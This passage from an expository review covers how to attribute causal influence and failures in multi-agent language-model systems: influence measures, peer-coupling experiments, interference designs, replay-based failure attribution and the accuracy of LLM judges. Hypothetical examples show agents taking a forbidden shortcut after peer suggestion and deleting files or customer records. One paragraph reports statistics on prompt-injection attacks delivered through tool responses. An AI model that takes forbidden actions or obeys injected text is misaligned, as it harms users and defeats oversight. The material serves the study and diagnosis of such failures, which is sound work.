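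s stands for all the other information B has. The first probability describes B's behaviour given A's actual action, and the second describes B's average behaviour when A's action varies as usual. The formula is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero if B ignores A.

Suppose B acts with probability 0.8 if A acts and 0.3 if A doesn't, and A acts half the time. B's average rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. When A acts, its influence is:

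0.8 × ln(0.8/0.55) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45) ≈ 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14 nats

A nat is a unit of information like the bit, but based on natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

The result depends on A's habits as well as B's responses. In the table below, B responds to A in exactly the same way in both rows:

| How often A acts | B's average rate | Influence when A acts | Influence when A does not act |
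|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0.55 | 0.14 nats | 0.13 nats |
| 95% of the time | 0.775 | 0.002 nats | 0.51 nats |

An action that A almost always takes gets a score near zero, because the formula compares it with A's usual behaviour, not inaction. The score also has no sign, so it would be the same if A's action made B less likely to act by the same amount. An investigator should therefore report the plain difference, 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, alongside the score.

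The calculation only makes sense if A chooses before B. In the basic version of the method, some agents always act first, so they can influence the others but the others can't influence them. Later versions measure the effect on B's action at the next step, so any agent can influence any other. Jaques and colleagues also hold fixed B's internal memory and what B can see. Otherwise, an earlier event that affected both A's action and B's memory could look like A influencing B. The researchers could do this because they had built the agents and could store every input. For an agent based on a language model, saving the full context serves much the same purpose.

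Jaques and colleagues trained agents in simulated games, using the measure to reward them for influencing others. In one game, the trained agent moved only when going after an apple. When it set off towards an apple that a second agent couldn't see, the second agent could infer from the movement that an apple was there, and its probabilities shifted. In a version where the agents could send messages, an agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10 per cent of time steps, so an average over a whole run would reveal little about the few steps where a message mattered.

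Du, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that a robot directly in another's path strongly affects where the other can go next, while a robot across the room hardly affects it. To test for influence in a particular situation, they draw the first agent's action from a rule that gives every action some chance of being chosen, then check whether the second agent's next state depends on that action. They prove that if one such rule reveals an influence, others will too. The choice of rule can still change how large the influence appears, as the table shows.

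### Peers and plain numbers

Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, measured how far language models move towards a neighbour's opinion, with opinions expressed on a scale from 0 to 100. Yang varied the neighbour's opinion, recorded the model's updated opinion each time, and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of the line is the "coupling gain". A gain of 0 means the model ignores the neighbour, and a gain of 1 means its opinion moves by as much as the neighbour's.

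| Model | Coupling gain | Shift if the neighbour says 80 instead of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.43 | 26 points |
| Qwen | 0.28 | 17 points |
| Gemini | 0.25 | 15 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 11 points |
| Claude | 0.15 | 9 points |

Yang then replaced the neighbour with an impersonal number. The gain hardly changed in the two models the preprint gives figures for. For DeepSeek it was 0.47 with the neighbour and 0.50 with the number, and for Claude 0.11 and 0.09.

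The neighbour's message caused the shift in the sense that matters for tracing an outcome, because a different message would have produced a different answer. But these results don't show that the model deferred to a peer or gave in to social pressure, since the same figure in a spreadsheet would apparently have shifted its answer as much. This affects the remedy, because instructing agents to be wary of their colleagues would do little good if any number in their context has the same effect. To show that an effect is specifically social, an experimenter has to keep the message the same and change only who it comes from.

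Yang calls the gain a measure of "evidence-coupling". That term may overstate what the test shows, because the comparison can't distinguish models treating a number as evidence from models just drifting towards it. The messages in the test also contained almost nothing but a number. The sender may matter more when the message is an argument or an order.

Some evidence suggests that how persuasive a message is depends on both the agent sending it and the agent reading it. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) estimates persuasion separately for each pair of models, on a scale where zero means no effect. Messages from Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated effect of 0.38 on Gemma 4-31B, 0.20 on GPT-5.4 Mini and about zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Messages from GPT-5.4 affected Gemma less than GPT-5.4 Mini (0.16 and 0.46), and their effect on Sonnet was again about zero. Calling an agent influential without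 saying which readers it influences would therefore be misleading.

### From one reader to a discussion

Yang's experiments suggest that tests of agents in pairs can badly mispredict how a group will behave. When groups of six copies of one model held a written discussion, the Claude and GPT-5.5 groups ended close together, with average spreads of 3.0 and 4.6 points. The DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen groups stayed split, with spreads between 59 and 76. Claude and GPT-5.5 converged even though they had the lowest coupling gains, while the model with the highest gain did not converge.

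A better predictor was how far a model moved when it read arguments from a whole group. That measure was about 0.2 for Claude and GPT-5.5 and at most 0.01 for the other three. Across sixteen models, its correlation with the final spread was −0.70. One of the sixteen stayed split despite scoring high on the measure, and all the groups had only six to ten members, so the relationship may not hold everywhere. Still, it is a reason to test agents in conditions as close as possible to those in which they interacted.

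Agreement within a group can also come from the model its agents share. Yang tested for this by starting the same discussion from different average opinions and comparing where the groups ended up. Groups that start higher should end higher if agents average one another's views, but all groups should end in the same place if the model tends toward a fixed answer. In discussions of how much of the Earth's surface is covered by water, groups of Qwen agents moved to the correct figure of about 71 per cent whether their average started at 15 or 90, while DeepSeek groups stayed near their starting average. Only the DeepSeek groups' conclusions depended on what their members had said at the start, though an observer who saw only the final agreement might credit discussion in both cases.

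### Interference on a shared channel

Most experiments assume that treating one subject doesn't change the outcomes of others. When this assumption fails, there is interference. Ogburn points out that a subject's outcome then depends on the treatments of everyone in the population. If an experimenter can send or withhold a message for each of ten agents, every agent has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible outcomes instead of two. Even a simple causal claim can become vague. If Alex responds to both Andy and Ari, the effect of Andy on Alex is undefined until we specify what Ari is doing.

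Suppose 100 agents share a message board, and 10 per cent of them would normally take a forbidden shortcut. An experimenter privately recommends the shortcut to some of them, which directly raises each recipient's chance of taking it by 20 percentage points. Recipients also post about the shortcut, and their posts raise every agent's chance by 4 percentage points for every 10 agents who received the recommendation.

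| Share of agents who receive the recommendation | Recipients who take the shortcut | Others who take it | Whole board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 10% | 10% |
| 25% | 40% | 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| 75% | 60% | 40% | 55% |
| 100% | 70% | – | 70% |

If the experimenter sends the recommendation to half the agents and compares the two halves, the difference is 20 points. The true effect of sending it to everyone rather than no one is 60 points. The comparison misses two thirds of that effect because the other half read the recipients' posts and so were partly treated. Adding agents to the board would not help, because the difference would still be 20 points.

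Interference can also make an effect look too big. Suppose 100 agents compete for 50 tasks, and the experimenter sends half of them a message telling them to claim tasks early. Those agents get 40 of the tasks and the others get 10, so 80 per cent of recipients get a task, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. The effect appears to be 60 points, but the message has only changed which agents got the tasks. If every agent received it, half of them would still get a task.

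### Designs for whole populations

The most direct solution is to randomise whole groups. The experimenter sets up separate boards, sends the recommendation to every agent on some boards and to no agent on the others, and compares the two sets. In the shortcut example this comparison gives the full 60 points, and in the task example it correctly gives zero. It doesn't show how much of the effect came through the agents' posts.

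Varying the share of treated agents across boards separates the effect of receiving the recommendation from the effect of other agents' posts. Some boards might have no recipients, some half and some all. On a half-treated board, agents without the recommendation take the shortcut 30 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent on an untreated board. That 20-point difference is the effect of other agents' posts. Recipients on the half-treated board take the shortcut 50 per cent of the time, and the additional 20 points are the effect of receiving the recommendation. This design needs more boards because the experimenter has to estimate results at several treatment shares.

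A third approach is to run isolated copies of one population, with the same agents and starting conditions, and measure how much their outcomes differ. Without this baseline, a difference between one treated board and one untreated board is hard to interpret, because two untreated boards might have differed just as much.

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) repeats whole simulated worlds in isolation to find what stays the same. In each world, 50 agents with personas and memories talk freely on three platforms. The researchers compare the worlds with an explicit model of chance and find that some pairings recur. If two agents pair up in world after world, the cause is probably something the worlds share, such as the personas, rather than a remark one agent happened to make in one world.

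All of these designs require the groups to be fully separate. Copies of an AI population that have no common message board may still share a folder, a memory store or access to the same web pages, and any of these could let one copy influence another.

### The Music Lab

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) randomly assigned 14,341 participants, mostly teenagers and young adults, to nine separate "worlds" on a website they built called the Music Lab. Participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. In the independent world, which received a fifth of the participants, nobody could see what others had chosen. In the other eight, people saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world.

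The researchers ran this experiment twice. The first run had 7,149 participants, each of whom saw the songs in a different random order. The second had 7,192, and those in the eight influence worlds saw the songs ranked by popularity. Each influence world had about 700 participants.

To measure unpredictability, Salganik and colleagues compared each song's share of downloads between every pair of the eight worlds and averaged the 28 differences. If a song had 10, 4 and 1 per cent of the downloads in three worlds, the differences would be 6, 9 and 3 points, for an average of 6. Some difference would arise by chance even if nobody influenced anybody, so the researchers also split the independent world randomly in half 1,000 times and measured the average difference between the halves.

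In both experiments, the songs' shares differed more between influence worlds than between random halves of the independent world. Success was also more unequal in all eight influence worlds than in the independent world. Songs that did best in the independent world never did very badly in the influence worlds, and those that did worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Both inequality and unpredictability were greater in the second experiment, where songs were ordered by popularity. This comparison is less secure because the two experiments recruited different people. For example, 36 per cent of participants were female in the first and 74 per cent in the second. The researchers doubted that these differences had much effect.

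Anyone who saw only one of these worlds could easily have attributed its hits to their quality. As Salganik and colleagues note, success looks predictable in retrospect because the participants seem to agree about what is good. The other worlds show that the same songs and the same kind of audience could have produced different hits. The experiment shows that seeing others' choices changed the outcomes, but it doesn't identify which downloads made a particular song popular.

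### One false vote

An experimenter can better estimate the effect of a single early action by creating one. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) added an artificial vote to randomly chosen new comments on a social news website. An artificial upvote made the next reader 32 per cent more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final rating by 25 per cent on average. An artificial downvote did not cause a comparable fall, because readers tended to correct it.

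The 32 per cent is an immediate effect, and the 25 per cent is a total effect. Each comment collects its own votes, so the website provided thousands of small populations to compare. These populations overlapped, because readers vote on many comments. If a boosted comment drew attention away from untreated ones, the untreated comments would have done worse than without the experiment, and the estimate would be somewhat too high.

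### The Music Lab with AI agents

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the Music Lab with 13 language models. For each model they created one independent world of 1,440 agents and 16 influence worlds of 720 agents each, or 168,480 agents in total. Every agent had a persona with its own musical tastes. Agents took turns to pick four of 48 newly generated songs by title, read the lyrics, and decide which to recommend. In half of the influence worlds, agents saw the number of earlier recommendations next to each title, with the titles in random order. In the other half, they saw the same counts, but the titles were ranked by them.

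Seeing the counts moved all 13 models away from the choices they made independently. On average, they diverged about nine times as much as the humans did when the order was random, and four times as much when it was set by popularity. Models designed to reason before answering generally diverged less. In the random-order worlds, unpredictability was higher for every model than for humans, but with ranked lists it was slightly lower for three of the reasoning models.

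The human and AI figures come from different tasks. The people listened to music and downloaded it, while the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. Each agent also had to examine exactly four songs. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human data as a rough benchmark. The comparison between AI worlds with and without visible counts is much stronger, because both used the same songs, models and method of creating personas.

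They also checked whether populations recovered from bad starts by comparing how well recommendations matched the songs' independent appeal in the first and second halves of each run. The match improved in 15 of the 16 human influence worlds. Among AI agents, it improved in some runs and worsened in others, and the average change with ranked lists was about zero. If that pattern holds elsewhere, early accidents may have more lasting effects among AI agents than among people, although longer runs might have shown some recovery.

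For every model, with ranked lists, the first 30 agents' choices in a world predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did. Early recommendations therefore plausibly shaped the results, but they weren't randomly assigned, so they don't show how much any one of them mattered. Starting some worlds with a single false recommendation, as Muchnik and colleagues did with votes, would test that directly.

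### Counting populations instead of agents

One study used 168,480 agents, but its results for each model in each influence condition come from only eight populations. The 720 agents in each population share a history, so an accident early in that history can affect all of them.

In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) treat each population as one observation. They put eight copies of a Qwen model in a population, gave each copy one of two private briefs, and had them spend 30 rounds discussing how to divide a budget. Other populations received the same briefs but held no discussion. Before and after, each agent took a ten-question personality test unrelated to budgets. Each population's score was the average change in its agents' answers, summed over five personality traits.

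In one of the two budget scenarios, eight populations held discussions and five didn't. There are 1,287 ways to choose which five of the 13 scores to label as coming from populations without discussions. The true labels gave the largest difference, so the p-value was 1/1,287, or about 0.0008. With only three populations in each condition, there are 20 ways to assign the labels, and because the test counts differences in either direction, the p-value can't go below 2/20 = 0.10. Adding agents to each population doesn't change that limit. With four populations in each condition, a p-value below 0.05 becomes possible.

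Zheng and colleagues also ran populations in which each agent wrote and reconsidered its views alone, with the same number of calls to the model but no partner. This gives a third level of change to compare:

| | Average change, community grants | Average change, workforce budget |
|---|---|---|
| Brief only | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Brief and writing alone | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Brief and discussion | 1.68 | 1.63 |

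About three quarters of the extra change seen with discussion also appeared when agents worked alone. The remainder was not statistically significant in either scenario (p = 0.14 and 0.39). The experiment is therefore good evidence that 30 rounds of activity changed the agents' answers, but weak evidence that having partners did. Without the solitary agents for comparison, a reader would probably have attributed all of the extra change to social influence.

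Agents in the same population were not always noticeably alike. The estimated correlation between them ranged from slightly below zero to 0.13, and at 0.13 eight agents provide about as much information as four independent ones. An analyst can't know the correlation in advance, but counting each population as one observation is safe whatever the correlation is.

In practice, group experiments need many runs. Suppose an experimenter runs 16 boards of 100 agents each and sends a risky suggestion to eight of the boards. An important file is lost on five of those eight boards and on one of the other eight. The apparent effect is large and 1,600 agents took part, but if the suggestion had no effect and the same six boards would have lost the file anyway, random assignment would produce a split at least this uneven about 12 per cent of the time.

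### From an average to a single event

Experiments on whole boards have the same limit as the earlier trial of B's recommendations. If the suggestion raises the share of boards that lose a file from 20 to 50 per cent, the probability that it made the difference on a particular board that received it and lost a file is between 60 and 100 per cent.

A message with an average effect of zero may still change the outcome in individual cases. It might cause a loss on a quarter of boards and prevent one on another quarter, perhaps because some agents rush to act on it while others stop to check.

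Small averages can similarly mislead when influence is concentrated in a few situations. If a message raises the chance of deletion by 60 percentage points in 5 per cent of situations and has no effect in the rest, its average effect is 3 percentage points. An investigator who relies on that average might dismiss the message in a case where it mattered. Rerunning the recorded failure from the moment before the message arrived avoids averaging over situations that have little to do with that failure.

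## Replaying a failed run

Replaying a run means restoring it to its state at a chosen step, changing that step or letting the agent choose again, and then letting all the agents continue. Suppose a team of AI agents loses a file at step 30. If the agents usually lose it when they continue from the recorded message at step 12, and usually keep it when that message is changed, then the message mattered in this run, whatever effect such messages have on average in other runs.

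### The decisive error

Research on failed teams of language-model agents mostly looks for the "decisive error", the earliest action whose correction would have turned failure into success. The definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Take a failed run and replace the action at step t with a correct one, leaving the earlier steps alone and letting the later ones follow from the change. Write Z = 1 if a run fails and Z = 0 if it succeeds. Then:

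D = all steps t for which Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

decisive error = the earliest step in D

The responsible agent is the one that acted at that step. The definition assumes agents take turns, so each step belongs to one agent.

Its first weakness is that "a correct action" can mean many things. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that had to use Wikipedia to estimate what someone could earn by collecting bottles. One agent repeatedly failed to find the price. A second agent, which was supposed to validate the work, then used an assumed price, and the team's answer was wrong. Xia and colleagues call the assumed price the decisive error. But if an ideal search would have found the real price, correcting the first failed search would also have fixed the answer, and that search came earlier. Which error counts as decisive therefore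 depends on how skilled one assumes the corrected agent to be.

Researchers also differ on what happens after the correction. In the original definition, the later actions are adjusted "to ensure correctness". *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead simulates the later steps again, as do Xia and colleagues, so the other agents can still make mistakes. Suppose one agent misreads a price at step 3 and another makes an unrelated arithmetic error at step 8. If every agent acts correctly after a correction, step 3 is decisive. If the second agent would make its error anyway, correcting either step alone still leaves a wrong answer, and the run has no decisive error.

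Often, correcting any one of several steps would have prevented the failure. For example, either a correct first post from A or a later check by D would have saved the archive. Choosing the earliest step is a convention, and it doesn't show that D's failure to check mattered less. *ASCon* (2026) drops the convention and treats the right answer as a set of faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps.

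### The Who&When benchmark

Researchers have tested most of these methods on Who&When, a collection of failures that Zhang, Yin and colleagues also built. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, all on questions that require work such as searching the web or reading files. An algorithm assembled the teams behind 126 of the failures, which average about 9 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and average about 50 steps.

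Three experts labelled the failures. Each took a third of them, named one responsible agent and one step for each failure, and marked any label they were unsure of. They then discussed the uncertain cases until all three agreed, and checked one another's work. This took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, and the experts were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. They worked from the logs, so the labels are judgements about corrections that nobody tested.

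The researchers then had language models look for the same agent and step in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step until a mistake appeared, or repeatedly halving the log and choosing the half that contained the mistake. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time, while the best method for naming the step was right only 14.2 per cent of the time. On the long hand-built runs, no method found the step more than 8.77 per cent of the time.

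Agent accuracy is an easier test than step accuracy. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a model can pick the wrong step and still get credit for the right agent, since the same agent may act many times. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time among five agents, but only 2 per cent of the time among 50 steps.

### Accuracy in late 2026

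Newer methods do much better than the first ones, though exact steps are still hard to find. *DeFA* (2026), which connects each step to the earlier steps it drew on and the later ones it affected, reached 52.7 per cent exact-step accuracy in its main comparison with the language model GLM-5.2. It beat the strongest rival by 7.6 to 9.8 points, depending on the model. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that its method had the best step accuracy in its own tests on both parts of Who&When, but every method it compares is still much worse at finding the step than at finding the agent.

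Scores are higher on a newer collection, Who&When Pro. The collection's builders took successful runs, put an error into each, and kept the 12,326 cases in which the run then failed, according to *ReCast* (2026). On the text-only cases, *DeFA* reports that simple step-by-step reading identified the exact step containing the error 66 to 72 per cent of the time, and that its own method did better.

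These labels come from an experiment, which may make them more reliable than the experts' labels. But planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the 70 per cent accuracy may not hold for natural failures.

### Having a model judge the record

Xia and colleagues accept the definition of the decisive error but don't rerun anything. Their program, AgentLocate, has a language model read the record and propose which agent made the error and at which step. Three evaluators, running on the same model with different instructions, then each give their own answer and a confidence rating. A vote weighted by confidence selects one answer. The researchers use the evaluators' comments to train the first model further, and the trained model makes the final diagnosis.

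With a small Qwen model reading each log in one go, and without being told the correct answer to the task, AgentLocate identified the right agent in 69 per cent of short runs and the right step in 38 per cent. On long runs, the figures were 62.5 and 16.7 per cent. These percentages are consistent with test sets of only 42 short runs and 24 long ones. With 16 right out of 42, the true step accuracy on short runs could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 53 per cent. Step accuracy on short runs also varied erratically with the number of evaluators. It was 17 per cent with one evaluator, 38 with three, 21 with five and 36 with seven. The reported 38 per cent comes from the best of these four settings, so it probably overstates the method's accuracy somewhat.

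A judge's mistakes also follow a pattern. The agents that AgentLocate and competing methods most often blamed wrongly tended to do checking or web searching. Xia and colleagues suggest that earlier mistakes first become visible in these agents' work. The same agents were also among those most often at fault, so a judge that has learned to blame them will often be right for poor reasons.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, have the model imagine the corrections explicitly. One language model lists suspicious steps, draws arrows between steps that depend on each other, and proposes a decisive error. A second model then examines that step and its neighbours in the diagram. To assess step i, the program takes a version of the record with steps 1 to i corrected and the later steps left as they were. The model predicts what final answer this would lead to, and the program measures how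 close that is to the right one:

credit for step i = closeness with steps 1 to i corrected − closeness with steps 1 to i−1 corrected

This differs slightly from the definition of a decisive error because it assumes that all the earlier steps have also been corrected. Leaving the later steps as recorded also makes it closer to a fixed-response effect than a total effect. The program draws an arrow only if the model classifies the earlier step as both necessary and sufficient for the later one. If D deletes a folder only when it is on C's list and B has recommended deleting it, neither the list nor the recommendation is sufficient alone, so neither would get an arrow to the deletion.

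When no single correction would fix a failure, Wang and colleagues choose the step whose correction would help most. In one case, a web-searching agent returned incomplete definitions for a programming puzzle, a coordinating agent passed them on, and a third agent made up a solution. The program chose the third agent's step, on the grounds that correcting either earlier step would have helped but not fully solved the problem.

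DCFA found the exact step in 44.8 per cent of short runs and 20.7 per cent of long ones, averaged over six language models, compared with 32.3 and 16.7 per cent for the strongest rival. Unlike AgentLocate, DCFA was given the correct answer to the task. The imagined corrections raised average accuracy over the two sets of runs only from 30.1 to 32.7 per cent, and increased the time for a diagnosis from about 32 seconds to about 300.

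### Rerunning the system

AgenTracer starts from actual reruns, unlike the similarly named AgentTrace, which ranks events in a trace graph. A language model that has the right answer goes through a failed run from the first step. At each step, it proposes a small correction that doesn't give away the whole solution, and the system runs again from there. The first step whose correction makes the rerun succeed becomes the label. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also put errors into successful runs and kept those that then failed. Together, the two procedures produced more than 2,000 labelled failures.

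They used these to train a small model, AgenTracer-8B, which diagnoses new failures by reading the log. It relies on reruns only for training, so its diagnosis of a new failure is still a judgement. The researchers report that it beat much larger models on Who&When by up to 18.18 per cent, and that its feedback improved other multi-agent systems' performance by 4.8 to 14.2 per cent. Xia and colleagues got much worse results when they applied the method to other base models. With their small Qwen model, it found the exact step in 12 per cent of short runs and none of the long ones. The different base model may explain part of the gap.

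Changing one step in a replay also changes later prompts, tool results and the way agents coordinate. These later changes are part of the step's total effect. Xia and colleagues object that they can make replay unstable, which is a fair concern if each change is tried only once. The way to deal with the instability is to run the same change many times.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) keeps the recorded actions before step k, has the same agent choose again at step k, and lets the run continue from there. Repeating this many times gives a success rate with a margin of error. The investigator can also force a particular action, replace what a tool returned, edit what the agent had read, or swap the model from step k onwards.

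Letting the agent choose again removes the need for an ideal correction, but it shows whether the agent might have acted differently by chance, not whether a better action would have helped. Suppose D's instructions are to delete every folder on C's list. D will then delete the archive in every rerun, so its decision will appear to make no difference, even though forcing D to do something else would have saved the archive.

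### How much credit one step deserves

Suppose a team of agents fails at a task, and an investigator suspects step k. The investigator runs the original set-up 20 times from the beginning, 20 times from just before step k, and 20 times from just after it.

| Kept from the failed run | Done afresh | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | 2 of 20 (10%) | 3–30% |
| The steps before k | Step k and all that follows | 11 of 20 (55%) | 34–74% |
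| The steps up to and including k | Only what follows k | 9 of 20 (45%) | 26–66% |

It is tempting to compare the first two rows and conclude that redoing step k raised the success rate by 45 percentage points. But 35 of those 45 points are still there when step k stays exactly as it was. The part that belongs to step k is the difference between the last two rows:

55% − 45% = 10 points

The first row is the wrong comparison because its runs also redo the steps before k. In the failed run, those steps had apparently gone better than usual. Perhaps the agents had already found the right document, which they rarely do. With that start, the team had a 55 per cent chance of success before step k, compared with 10 per cent for a team starting from scratch. After step k it still had a 45 per cent chance, but the recorded run failed. So most of what went wrong in this run happened after step k.

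With only 20 runs per row, even the 10 points are very uncertain. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 20 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 20) ≈ 0.157

The 95 per cent margin of error is about twice the standard error, or 31 points, so the effect of redoing step k could be anywhere from a 21-point drop in the success rate to a 41-point rise. If step k made no difference and the 20 successes were divided between the two sets of runs by chance, a gap of at least two successes would occur about three times in four. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 190 runs in each row, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true 10-point difference would take about 390.

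The misleading comparison, between the first two rows, looks much more reliable. Its 45-point gap has a 95 per cent interval of about 20 to 70 points, so an investigator who checked only for statistical significance would confidently blame the wrong step.

Shah recognises that redoing a step also redoes everything after it. An early step that made no difference can therefore seem important, because redoing it gives the agents another chance at a later step that mattered. *Causal Agent Replay* compares each set of reruns with the recorded failure and picks the *latest* step from which rerunning still makes a clear difference to the outcome, which Shah calls the point of commitment.

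In the example, restarting at step k rescues 55 per cent of runs, and restarting at step k+1 still rescues 45 per cent. Both rates are clearly above zero, so the rule skips step k and moves on to later steps. Subtracting each success rate from the one before it also rules out step k. Suppose further reruns show that restarting at step k+2 rescues 40 per cent of runs, but restarting at step k+3 rescues only 5 per cent. Both methods would then pick step k+2, the last step before the rate drops sharply.

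They can disagree when the chance of rescue falls gradually. Suppose that restarting from six successive steps rescues 55, 45, 35, 25, 15 and 5 per cent of runs, and that restarting any later rescues none. Each of the first five steps lowers the chance of rescue by 10 percentage points, and the sixth lowers it by 5. With 20 runs per step and an ordinary bootstrap interval, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results, Shah's rule requires at least four successes to rule out zero, so it would choose the fourth step, which has five. With 200 runs per step, it would choose the sixth, although that step did the least damage. The rule finds the last step with a real chance of rescue, which may not be where the team lost most of its chances.

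The rule does have one advantage when there are few replays. Nine successes in 20 clearly differ from certain failure, but not from 11 successes in 20. An investigator can therefore often tell where a run could still have been saved long before they can estimate how much any one step lowered its chance of success.

Shah tested the program only on small artificial models with known causes, where it identified the right step. For failures that need two mistakes together, the program divides the credit using Shapley values.

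The example also raises a doubt about AgenTracer's labels. As published, its procedure reruns the system once for each correction and stops at the first success. If a rerun has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding even when the correction has no effect, the chance of at least one success in the first ten steps is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. The procedure would then label a step that had nothing to do with the failure. Rerunning the system several times with each correction, and the same number of times without it, would guard against this.

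### The case for running the counterfactual

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished record can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely happened alongside it. If someone claims that an agent failed *because of* something in its history, they want to see the same agent continue from the same point with only that thing changed. They describe four kinds of change:

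- repairing errors in the history
- keeping the words the same but attributing them to a different source
- replacing the history with harmless text of the same length
- inserting an error where there was none

The second kind matters a great deal when agents read one another. In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, models openly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory than when the same words appeared to come from their own reasoning.

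The first piece of evidence shows how a pattern in finished records can mislead. In a collection of attacks on AI agents, 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks reached the agent through the response of an online service, but 84.6 per cent of all the classifiable tasks delivered the attack that way. The first figure alone would make such responses look especially dangerous. After adjustment for the type of attack and the behaviour it aimed at, the odds ratio for success by this route was 1.15 (where 1 means no difference), with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02.

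The second piece of evidence shows that reruns can agree with one another and still differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated task at 24 different points and restored each saved state five times. A fixed script, with no language model involved, continued the task from each point while the simulator made some tool calls fail at random. The five copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. This happened because the saved state left out how far the program had got in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved and restored that too, every copy matched the original.

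A replay can depart from the original run without anyone noticing. Checking that restored copies agree with one another is not enough to catch this, because they can all be wrong in the same way. In the test, the final grade was the same in every case, so the differences never changed whether the task succeeded. The test did not measure how often such differences would lead to a wrong attribution. Exact replay may not be possible when a company hosts the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent one hosted model the same requests with the same random seed, and none of the four responses they could compare matched, although a model they ran themselves reproduced all 34.

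They propose a reporting standard with two parts:

1. Anyone who attributes a failure to something in an agent's history should provide evidence from an intervention in that case. Alternatively, they can use a method that has been validated on a representative set of cases where somebody did run the intervention, and report how well calibrated and how uncertain it is.
2. Before interpreting a replay, they should measure how well an unedited replay matches the original. If they need an exact match, they should report how often they get one. If they only need similar success rates, they should set an acceptable difference in advance and repeat the runs.

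Pakhomov and Nijkamp say that several existing methods, including Shah's, run interventions, but that none of them reports this second measurement. Neither of their own experiments applies the full standard or tests a judge. They argue against relying on judges mainly on logical grounds.

The standard also leaves open what to restore. Suppose an agent has already deleted a file. If the investigator corrects the message in the agent's history but leaves the file deleted, the replay starts from a situation that might never have arisen, and it shows only how the corrected history affects the agent from then on. To measure the message's whole effect, the investigator has to start before the deletion, so that the file can survive. With several agents, the restored state must also include what each had read and any folders or message boards they shared.

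### When a judge is still useful

A judge needs only the record of a run, which is useful when rerunning it would be unsafe or impossible. Repeating an agent's steps could do further harm if it sent emails or moved money, and might no longer be possible if it used a website that has since changed. Shah leaves tools with real side effects out of scope and uses imitation tools instead. An investigator may also be unable to rerun the system because a developer has withdrawn the model, or because the system belongs to somebody else and only its records are available.

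Judges are also fast and inexpensive. DCFA takes about five minutes per failure, and reading the whole log takes about 15 seconds. Rerunning a 50-step failure 20 times from every step would take 1,000 partial runs, about as much work as 510 complete ones. Xia and colleagues report that AgentLocate cost $0.15 on the long runs in Who&When, compared with $3.20 for AgenTracer. Both figures include training, so they don't show what it would cost to rerun each new failure.

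A judge's diagnosis is often wrong and may be hardest to trust where it would save the most work. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that judges can be unreliable on long records, and that the labelled examples needed to train better ones are expensive and often ambiguous. Under Pakhomov and Nijkamp's standard, a judge would be acceptable if it had been validated against real interventions. The original Who&When labels can't provide that validation because they are expert opinions. Who&When Pro comes closer, but only for planted errors.

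When a rerun is possible, a judge can narrow the search. If it picks three suspicious steps, rerunning the system 20 times from just before and just after each one takes at most 120 partial runs instead of 1,000. Twenty runs from each point are enough to find a step that changed the chance of success by about 50 percentage points, but not one that changed it by 10. The investigator should also rerun the system from a few steps the judge didn't pick. If many runs succeed from a point after the last suspicious step, the failure was still avoidable there, and the judge missed something that happened later.

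## Dividing responsibility among agents

Suppose three AI agents, P, Q and R, review proposed changes to a company's software. The system merges a change into the program if at least two of them approve it. All three approve a change that then deletes customer records. A but-for cause is an event without which the outcome would not have happened. If the reviewers decided independently, none of the three approvals is a but-for cause, because the other two would have been enough. For the same reason, a search for a single error whose correction would have saved the records would find nothing.

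The but-for test also gives the wrong answer when one cause pre-empts another, bringing about the outcome before the other can. Suppose the system merges a change as soon as it has two approvals. P approves at 9:00 and Q at 9:01, which triggers the merge. R approves at 9:02, after the merge. Without P's approval, Q and R would have merged the change a minute later, so P's approval fails the test just as R's does, even though P's contributed to the merge and R's didn't.

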